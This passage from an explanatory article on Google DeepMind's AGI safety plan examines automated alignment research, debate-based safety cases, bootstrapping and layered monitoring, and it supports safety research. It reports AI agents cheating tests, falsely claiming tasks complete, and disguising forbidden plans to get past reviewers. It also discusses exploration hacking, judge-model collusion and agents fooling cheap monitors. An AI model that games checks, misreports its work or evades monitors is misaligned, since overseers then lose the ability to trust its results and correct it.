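Irving, Korbak and Hilton argue that this saves people less work than it seems to. Suppose every model trained with the new method passes a thousand tests for deception. The results are good evidence only if a deceptive model would have failed some of the tests. To know that, people need an argument about the whole setup, including the AI doing the research, the data and tools it can use, and the tests. They would need the same kind of argument for a safety method they had designed themselves. In this sense the automated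 scheme "collapses" into a human-designed one in which AI fills in the details, and it needs just as much scrutiny.

Developers might argue that the tests are reliable as long as the AI doing the research doesn't optimise against them too hard, but they would still have to explain why the limit on optimisation is strict enough.

Several known problems could make the argument hard to complete:

- The models may know that some reasoning is flawed without being able to show people where, as with obfuscated arguments.
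- People may be wrong in a consistent way, so that asking them the same question in different words produces the same mistake.
- Each step of a long piece of work may look safe although the whole is not.

The alternative is for people to read the AI system's reasoning and check for themselves why the new method should work. This avoids the collapse but gives people a harder job, and Irving, Korbak and Hilton advise developers to decide in advance who will do it and what evidence will be enough. In one of their examples of how evidence could mislead, an AI researcher rewords a harmless request until a model misbehaves. The result looks like something that could happen in ordinary use, but hardly anyone would send that exact wording. People can recognise this only if they know in detail how the AI researcher found the example.

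*Automation collapse* also recommends asking whether a scheme needs so much automation. If developers have good reason to think that an AI doing safety research would discover any dangerous behaviour in a model, they may be able to get the same benefit by training one model to provoke bad behaviour in another. This simpler arrangement is easier to analyse and secure, and it may work with weaker models, so developers could start using it earlier. Google DeepMind's preference for debate fits this advice, since people design the rules and AI supplies the arguments.

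The essay shows that people need a reason to trust the tests, but not that such a reason is always hard to find. If an AI system writes a proof that a computer can check, people can rely on the check without following the proof. How serious a problem automation poses therefore depends on how much safety research can be checked in a similar way.

### Why safety research is hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, including Irving, argues that much safety research is hard to judge. In the paper, a task is "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success, such as writing the code for an experiment, and "fuzzy" if experts can reasonably disagree about the result, such as deciding what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they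 can't define a bus exactly. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

One such task is estimating how likely it is that the next AI model is *scheming*, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Developers can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to cause serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal activity, or experiments on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge from these results how likely the real model is to be scheming. Research that makes AI more capable is easier to check, because researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust the training.

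Scientists often correct bad judgements, but this can take a long time. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. But if developers wrongly conclude that a model is safe and deploy it, they may discover the mistake only after the model causes harm.

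The AI system that does the research can also skew it. If developers train an AI researcher on human approval, the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones people don't notice. Other mistakes may be so unlike human ones that reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports on current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but this may change as the tasks get harder to verify.

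Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI systems doing safety research are not scheming. They argue that these systems could still, without any sabotage, produce a convincing case for deploying a model that is scheming.

A safety assessment can even be wrong when every study in it is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies find no sign of scheming in a model, and that each study would miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is

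$$0.2^{10}\approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that they would all miss the scheming if it is. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, about half a million times higher. Studies by copies of one AI system are especially likely to be related in this way, because the copies have the same training and the same internal parameters. The relationship can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this to be impossible becomes unreliable at once.

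When people can't judge research directly, they can evaluate the process that produced it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes these two kinds of evaluation and points out that people usually do both. For example, they read a scientist's paper but also consider the scientist's training and record. With an AI researcher, evaluating the process soon becomes circular, because developers need to know whether the AI system is trustworthy in order to rely on its research about whether AI systems are trustworthy.

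Carlsmith finds it reassuring that the same difficulties can slow the automation of other valuable work, including AI capabilities research, because many people will then have a reason to solve them. This is only partly reassuring if Bowkis and colleagues are right that progress in capabilities is mostly easy to measure, because companies could then automate much of that research without learning to judge the fuzzier parts of safety research.

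### Using each generation to judge the next

One way out of the circle is to start with an AI system that people can still check. The 2025 plan suggests *bootstrapping*, in which developers use the previous, already aligned generation of AI as the judge when they train the next one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Developers align a first model that is still weak enough for people to check thoroughly.
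2. They train a somewhat stronger second model, with the first as the judge or as an assistant to human judges.
3. They look for remaining faults in the second model and decide whether it is aligned well enough to trust.
4. If it is, they use it to judge a third model, and then repeat the process.

In an automated research programme, each generation of AI systems would help work out how to align the next. This requires the gap between generations to stay small enough that aligning the new model is within the old one's abilities. The plan's assumption of approximate continuity makes such a small gap more plausible.

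One objection is that errors pass from one generation of models to the next. A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which would make it at most as well aligned as the judge, and probably less. There is also no fully aligned model to start from.

The reply is that alignment could also improve from one generation to the next. A more powerful model is better at finding situations where a model would behave badly. Developers can train its successor on those situations, so the successor gets a wider range of training than its predecessor did.

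Both effects are plausible, and the outcome depends on their relative size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first model has 100 hidden faults. Each new model inherits the faults that remain and acquires 10 more, and developers then find and fix a share $f$ of the total. If one generation ends up with $m_n$ faults, the next will have

$$m_{n+1}=(1-f)(m_n+10).$$

If developers find 20% of the faults each time, the number falls to 88 in the second generation and eventually settles at 40. If they find only 5%, it rises to 104.5 and eventually settles at 190. Engels and colleagues don't allow for such repairs in their calculation, in which every step in a chain of overseers has to succeed.

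However, the example assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If all generations learn from similar data, they may all miss the same faults. A judge with the same unwanted goal as the model it judges might also collude with it by not reporting bad behaviour. The reply is therefore strongest for faults that any sufficiently capable model would recognise once it came across them.

### A safety case for an AI researcher

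In May 2025, a month after Google DeepMind published its plan, AISI researchers described how developers might use debate to supervise an AI system that does research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer would have to make. The researchers call it a sketch because many details are hypothetical and depend on future research.

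The system is a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company, and it might sabotage research, for example by producing false results. The company uses two copies of the agent. One discusses ideas with developers and helps them plan research, but can't run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers might ask this second copy to improve a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. It would then use the computers freely for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, do one or two weeks of human work, and send back something like a research paper. The developers would reset the data centre afterwards.

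The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, though they say another protocol with similar properties would work. Prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments, so the agent would be of little use on questions where a small error in one sub-claim can overturn the conclusion.

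### Why training has to continue

The third claim is needed because an agent's own results will lead to experiments unlike any it saw in training, and the honesty it may have learned there might not extend to them. Buhl and colleagues therefore want developers to keep training the agent while they use it, so that they can correct new kinds of mistakes soon after they appear.

This works only if the mistakes made before the next correction do little damage. Buhl and colleagues use a result from Paul Christiano's work on such "low-stakes" settings. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with using an aligned system can be kept within a constant multiple of

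$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T},$$

where $\rho$ is the most that any single decision can cost, $k$ is the delay before retraining and $T$ is the number of decisions. Dividing by $T$ gives an average loss per decision proportional to $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$. The limit on the average therefore halves when the agent has made four times as many decisions, and also when developers retrain it twice as quickly. But if one decision could cause a catastrophe, $\rho$ is so large that the limit is meaningless.

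Buhl and colleagues think their setting plausibly has low stakes. The copy that talks to developers can influence the world only by persuading them. The other copy can act only inside the data centre or through the information it sends out, and the resets make it harder for that copy to carry out a plan over several sessions. The researchers also limit the questions to topics where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and exclude questions that involve value judgements.

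These restrictions fit a question about computer code better than one about whether to deploy the next model. If developers released a much stronger system because of one false research paper, the damage could be enormous even if the agent never left its data centre. The low-stakes argument therefore depends on both what the agent can do directly and how people use its results.

### The gaps in the safety case

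The biggest gap that Buhl and colleagues identify concerns the first claim. An agent might avoid certain strategies during training so that the training can't reinforce them, which is called *exploration hacking*. In a debate, for instance, Alice might never use a strong counterargument because she doesn't want people to learn about it. Her results would stop improving, and the developers might think she had reached her best play.

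Developers would need evidence that the agent isn't giving up much reward in this way. One idea is to freeze Alice after training and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Developers could also let a trusted model make many attempts at the same task and use the best of them to estimate how much an agent should be able to discover. Buhl and colleagues consider this more tractable than looking for scheming, because reward is easier to define. But they say they don't currently know how to get a guarantee, and they expect it to require new ways of examining the inside of a model.

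They also assume that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough, and that a debate can be designed so that obfuscated arguments don't win. They don't think their sketch is enough yet to make a strong case for safety.

A year later, three of its four authors joined Bowkis in questioning whether existing forms of debate could support an overall safety assessment. Even if the assessment is broken into smaller questions, someone still has to make judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the real one. Breaking it up helps if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is still unclear how far this is true of safety research.

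They also argue that the answers are hard to combine. Debate usually treats a claim as the conclusion of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain results whose errors may be related. Prover-estimator debate can represent some of these relationships, but its general guarantee is realistic only for a few sub-claims at a time. An assessment based on hundreds of studies would have to use a different method or much less evidence.

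Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to get that smaller body of evidence. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of a large collection of research. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could predict the original research's conclusions from them alone. People would have less to read and fewer related errors to account for, but they would still have to judge whether the original conclusions were right.

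### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

Anthropic has tried automating safety research that is easier to score. Earlier in 2026, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues let AI agents propose and test ideas for weak-to-strong generalisation, using a measure of success that people had chosen. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this kind of work to ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose faults that public tests can measure, and contrasted them with problems such as scalable oversight, where results are hard to judge.

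Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, then received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

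Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten faults, and in all seven the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have benefited from luck. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

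Another experiment is closer to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. So a weaker model brought a stronger one most of the way to the developer's own standard on this audit. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit, which covered only ten known faults, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some training on alignment-related data.

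### How Anthropic supervised them

Chen and colleagues supervised the agents with tests and AI monitors. A separate program scored each trained model and kept the test questions hidden from the agents. Before a method could run, one Claude monitor read its code to check that it did not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with a short paper in which the agent had to explain its method before seeing any results. Afterwards, a third monitor searched the records of the agents' work, including their chains of thought, for signs of cheating.

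It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it created training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and Chen and colleagues included none of them in their reported results.

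The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, which includes only what the monitoring caught. Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on suspected cheating by agents based on the same model, so it might have missed the same things they did. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a researcher more intent on reward might manipulate the evaluation.

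The agents also tended to have similar ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used the same family of training techniques. This did little harm here because a test scored each method separately. It would matter much more in a safety assessment that counted agreement among many AI agents as independent evidence.

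Chen and colleagues don't mention debate or MONA when describing their supervision, though one project can't show whether other laboratories use them. Both methods are meant to improve the rewards used to train a model, whereas the researchers used existing models as agents without training them further. The agents had to get a method approved before seeing its results, which resembles MONA's approval feedback. But the monitors checked whether the agents had followed the rules, not whether a method was promising, and the agents still chose their next step based on earlier scores.

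Debate would help more where no good test exists. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults as a weakness of their approach, because without a test the agents have nothing to optimise. If an AI researcher proposed a new test for such a fault, people would have to judge whether it measured the right thing. Researchers could study whether debate helps with that judgement by adapting an exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose, in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

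## How did people outside Google DeepMind respond?

Most commenters welcomed Google DeepMind's decision to publish the plan. They disagreed about whether AGI is a clear enough idea to plan for, how well the methods will work as AI improves, how debate could be used to supervise an agent at work, and whether Google would accept the trade-offs. As of October 2026, there is no public evidence that Google uses debate or MONA to train the Gemini models it releases.

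### Is AGI clear enough to plan for?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, told the news site TechCrunch that AGI is too loosely defined for scientists to evaluate rigorously, according to Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. A Google spokesperson replied that the approach fits more than one definition of AGI and that the argument does not depend on a strict one.

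This is a good answer for amplified oversight, because an overseer needs help as soon as they can no longer judge an output, whether or not the system counts as AGI. Models far short of AGI have already misled their raters. Khlaaf's objection has more force against the forecasts. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, but people can check that forecast only if they agree on what counts as powerful AI. The plan's example, Exceptional AGI, narrows the question, but "a wide range of non-physical tasks" still leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

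Nolan also cites Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University. Marcus has written that AI based on large language models cannot match human intelligence in every domain, partly because people have common sense and can learn from relatively few examples. If he is right, developers may need a new paradigm to reach AGI, and Google DeepMind would have to rethink its approach. Amplified oversight could still be useful for narrower systems that outperform people at one task, such as drafting contracts.

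It is also hard to test whether AI will speed up its own development. Albanie told Filan that whether this will happen is a separate question from when, and that evidence about timing is easier to get if progress is smooth. On whether it will happen, he recommended the work of Forethought, a research group that has analysed how a feedback loop might begin in software and spread to chip design and then to industry. On timing, he admired the measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. He added that METR's tasks need little background knowledge, whereas people in real jobs spend time getting to know a project. A model might absorb the same material almost at once, so the measurements could understate what AI can do. Examining the arguments led Albanie to spend more of his research time on the fastest scenarios.

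Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised Google DeepMind in issue 407 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, for being honest about misalignment. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that, as its cars became more capable, one of them might decide to run over crowds of people. He was puzzled that such statements from AI companies attract so little attention.

Clark found little in the plan surprising. He compared it to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which each safety method has holes but the others cover them. He was praising a competitor whose paper, Nolan reports, criticised Anthropic for putting comparatively little emphasis on training, oversight and security. But he also thought the leading laboratories were all tackling the problem in much the same way, so he was partly endorsing his own company's approach.

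### What if progress jumps?

Anthony Aguirre, co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan the plan was an "admirable effort" but "much more is needed". He thinks developers are far closer to building superhuman systems than to understanding how to control them, if control is possible at all.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the paper in detail in *On Google's Safety Plan*. He praised Google DeepMind for publishing it and stating its assumptions openly, but called the assumption of approximate continuity "scary as all hell". He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had each been a fairly abrupt jump, at least to outsiders, and expected more jumps once AI contributes to its own development.

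A co-author of the plan replied that those jumps are well within the plan's notion of continuity, and that the approach should handle larger ones. A new release can look like a leap to users even though its developers saw steady improvement. The co-author also conceded that continuous progress can be very fast, and that the assumption of continuity could be wrong.

Zvi also argued that smooth progress in ability can produce sudden changes in behaviour, because new strategies start to pay off once an AI system passes some threshold. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a coding agent gains 1 when it gets a faulty program past its reviewer and loses 4 when the reviewer catches it. If it succeeds with probability $p$, cheating earns it on average

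$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. Now suppose $p$ rises steadily over four generations of the agent, from 0.70 to 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The first two agents would lose by cheating and the third would break even, but the fourth would gain. A developer who only counted attempts to cheat might see none for three generations and then a great many. A developer who measured how well each agent *could* fool a reviewer would have had some warning. Continuity is therefore more useful to a developer who tests what models are able to do as well as what they usually do.

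Zvi accepted that Google DeepMind should plan mainly for steady progress, but he wanted at least a rough plan for a sudden jump. He thought an alarm button was not enough if nobody had settled who may press it and what happens next. He also thought companies needed to make strong commitments in advance, because there would be great pressure not to stop.

Filan raised a related problem in his interview with Albanie, recorded shortly after the plan came out. If AI accelerates research, the company might need new safety measures every three days, and later every day and a half. Albanie answered that developers would keep estimating how far ahead their current measures would remain adequate. When research moved quickly, AI systems would have to do much of the work of devising new measures. If developers could not gain enough confidence in that arrangement, progress would have to stop. He thought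 the complexity of setting it up would probably be one reason to stop.

Filan wondered how this reliance on AI fitted with Google DeepMind's statement that its approach is not primarily aimed at automating safety research. Albanie described the plan as a diversified portfolio that would focus on automated safety research if AI development accelerated sharply. In the fastest scenarios, the approach would therefore become more like the plans Google DeepMind contrasts it with.

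### Is five years far enough ahead?

Google DeepMind looked at evidence about roughly the next five years when it assumed that the current paradigm would continue. Filan asked when the argument would stop working. He suggested a crude rule: if a paradigm has lasted about twelve years without failing, its chance of failing in any one year is around one in twelve. At that rate, the chance that it would last another five years is

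$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^5\approx 0.65.$$

This rule ignores everything researchers know about AI, such as the finding that developers could feasibly keep increasing training computation until 2030. Still, five years is a long time in a young field. Albanie replied that the plan does not depend on what happens after those five years, and that the company would very probably revise it before then.

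Zvi was more worried that the plan's short horizon excludes slower research, such as applying formal methods to AI. He thought this was reasonable for one company but would be a major mistake if everyone did it. Ideally, universities would do the slower work, but he saw them contributing little and thought Google was well placed to do it itself.

### Can oversight keep up?

Zvi expects amplified oversight to fail once AI is capable enough, and sees the dispute as being about how far it will get before then. Google DeepMind partly agrees, since it expects an overseer to cope only with a system moderately more capable than the overseer. But Zvi was pessimistic even about that, and wrote that the whole thing "feels hopeless".

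One of Zvi's reasons was that debate sets a much lower bar than the standard, which describes a person who understands all of an AI system's reasons. Debate provides an opponent who points out flaws. Debate also requires that two evenly matched models do not collude, and that judging an answer is reliably easier than producing one.

In debate's defence, an overseer needs only the reasons that would change the verdict, and an opponent has an incentive to supply them. But the opponent has to be able to put those reasons into words. Zvi doubted that anyone could write down all the correlations a language model relies on, or that people would understand them if someone did. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

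Zvi proposed testing oversight without superhuman AI by using weaker judges. For example, people who have never learned to program could judge code with AI assistance, but without any outside help that would be unavailable when overseeing superhuman AI. The same test would work for graduate economics or poetry. Google DeepMind also wants to test oversight where AI surpasses people, but it proposes using expert judges and harder problems.

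Carro and colleagues have since run a similar experiment. Debate made members of the public more accurate, but they were still far from reliable. People who cannot program would be an even better stand-in for an overseer who lacks the concepts needed to follow an argument.

One forum reader doubted that any experiment with current systems could be convincing, because the trends might not continue up to AGI. The same reader believed that debate requires honest debaters, although its zero-sum rules are meant to remove that requirement. One of the plan's authors cited the theorems that support those rules, but accepted that training may not find the strategies the theorems describe.

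### Better judgements and better models

Zvi also complained that amplified oversight only detects misalignment, and that the plan for removing it is simply to train the model on what the overseer finds. A model trained this way might learn only to look aligned. Albanie's account to Filan partly answers this complaint, because it describes producing good labels as the first step. The plan relies on guiding model behaviour and robust training for the rest.

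Filan was not sure that the last two steps were separate. Researchers more commonly divide the problem into giving the right feedback and preventing a model from pursuing a bad goal that the feedback never rewarded. Google DeepMind's last two steps both concern how to train a model, and the same technique could serve either. Albanie agreed that they overlap, but said that one emphasises getting the most out of expensive labels while the other emphasises generalisation.

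Another reader called amplified oversight RLHF with extra steps, and argued that it would be worthwhile only if RLHF already worked and its one fault was that outputs were getting too complex to rate. One of the plan's authors replied that RLHF does work on current models. The reader disagreed, arguing that users can still easily get these models to break their rules and that RLHF does not make a model care about what people intended. The two were judging RLHF by different standards. RLHF has made models more useful and better behaved on ordinary requests, but that does not show what a model would do if it could gain by deceiving its rater.

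This stems from a disagreement about how likely misalignment is. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin told Rohin Shah, the plan's first author and the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, that most people in AI safety expect AI systems to end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless developers make a massive effort to prevent it. Shah sees no particularly compelling argument that this happens by default. People who share his view can accept a plan that improves on today's methods and corrects problems as they appear, but those who expect misalignment by default will want much stronger evidence before trusting it.

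Zvi was also sceptical about limiting how hard an AI system optimises, the part of the plan that includes myopic training. He thought this meant deliberately making the AI less intelligent, which would be expensive and often ineffective. He also questioned the intuition that cheating is harder to find than the intended behaviour, because people who compete to finish video games as fast as possible often find it much easier to exploit a game's faults than to play it properly.

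The example counts against the satisficer and the quantilizer, which depend on that intuition, but much less against MONA. In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, myopic training prevented cheating even though cheating was very easy. The objection about cost does apply to MONA, as its inventors concede.

### When would anyone debate an agent's actions?

People can debate a finished contract before anyone signs it, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions, some with immediate effects. One forum reader asked whether developers would have to keep stopping the agent to hold another debate, or would simulate its work and debate randomly chosen moments. One of the plan's authors replied that nobody has to stop the agent, because the debate can happen afterwards.

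This answer is satisfactory during training. The agent can work in a closed test environment while the system records its actions. The debaters can then argue about the record, and the verdict becomes the reward. MONA already works similarly, since the overseer can rate recorded steps as long as the rating ignores their outcomes.

If a deployed agent has already transferred money or deleted a database, a later debate can help prevent a repeat but cannot undo the damage. The reader therefore asked whether debate was meant to audit deployed systems or to prevent harm. The author expected it to serve as an audit. Preventing harm during deployment would then depend on the agent's training and on the second line of defence, such as limits on what the agent can access.

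Even an audit cannot hold a debate about everything. Shah and colleagues propose that a cheap monitor check all outputs and pass the suspicious or unclear ones to a more expensive one, which could use amplified oversight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The cheap monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, so the debates have to cover only 10,094 actions, about 1% of the total. If a debate correctly condemns 90% of the harmful actions it considers, the whole system catches

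$$0.95\times 0.90\approx 86\%$$

of them. The reader worried that a capable agent would learn to fool the cheap monitor. If it flagged only 20% of the harmful actions, the system would catch 18%, and even perfect debates could raise that only to 20%.

The author agreed that developers should watch for this, but said that one can object to any alignment method by supposing that it has failed and that the AI then evades every other defence. In the author's view, a useful criticism must explain why a particular monitor would fail. That is fair, though the calculation shows that the whole arrangement can be no better than its weakest part. Zvi raised a related doubt about layered defences. If a model has become misaligned despite its judge, a monitor based on the same judge will probably miss the problem too. Shah and colleagues want the monitor's errors to differ from those of the training signal,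 which Zvi thought would be very hard.

### Will Google pay for it?

One reader, who liked the summary but had not read most of the paper, wrote that safety at Google DeepMind depended less on good plans than on whether the leadership would agree to "moderately costly things", and believed the same of Anthropic. When someone asked what the safety team should do differently in that case, the reader replied "maybe nothing".

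Another reader wanted to know two things about the company:

- Would it commit to halting its most advanced research if it could not make a robust safety case?
- Could its safety team veto the development or release of a system it considered unsafe?

The reader thought that without both conditions, the plan would do little to protect people from Google DeepMind's own actions. A third person disagreed, arguing that a moderate safety budget could achieve a great deal even if the leadership would accept neither condition. Albanie said that progress would have to stop if safety measures could not keep up, but that does not answer these questions, because he was explaining the logic of the plan and did not say who would have the power to stop progress.

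A more suspicious reader said that AI companies' safety plans never seem to recommend anything that would seriously slow the companies down, and expected a company to change or ignore any plan that did. Others replied that such plans are valuable even if they are not binding, because they make it easier for governments to take the risks seriously.

Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (April 2025) contrasted the plan with the determination of the Trump administration and many industry leaders to beat China to AGI. By August 2026, Google was also under pressure from American rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines in recent months, the company was struggling to keep top researchers, and a management reshuffle was drawing DeepMind closer to the rest of Google. A safety method that lowers performance is harder to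 defend in a company that is trying to catch up, though these reports do not show that Google cut its safety work.

For this reason, one forum participant recommended looking for safety methods that also improve the product. Debate may be one. In Google DeepMind's own experiment, it kept a model's accuracy from collapsing during training, which a developer would want even without any concern about misalignment. MONA is harder to justify on those grounds because it can prevent a model from learning excellent plans that its overseer does not understand. Whether Google adopts MONA would therefore be better evidence of its willingness to give up performance for safety.

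Shah, who stressed that his opinions were his own, told Wiblin in an interview that a company like Google produces a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that this model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints. A change meant to improve safety can affect other constraints in ways nobody anticipated. His account suggests that a safety method could take a long time to reach Gemini even if the leadership supported it.

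The company clearly funds research on amplified oversight. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an overview of the company's safety work, names amplified oversight first in its list of safety teams. But research costs much less than changing how the company trains its main product. Google could disclose such a change in a model card, which accompanies a new model, or in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies in response.

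The lack of public evidence of adoption does not show that Google's leaders rejected either method. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and researchers are still working out how to keep the critic in a debate from exploiting the judge. Google may also use a method without announcing it. In June 2026 the company published a separate plan, part of its second line of defence, for limiting harm when alignment fails.
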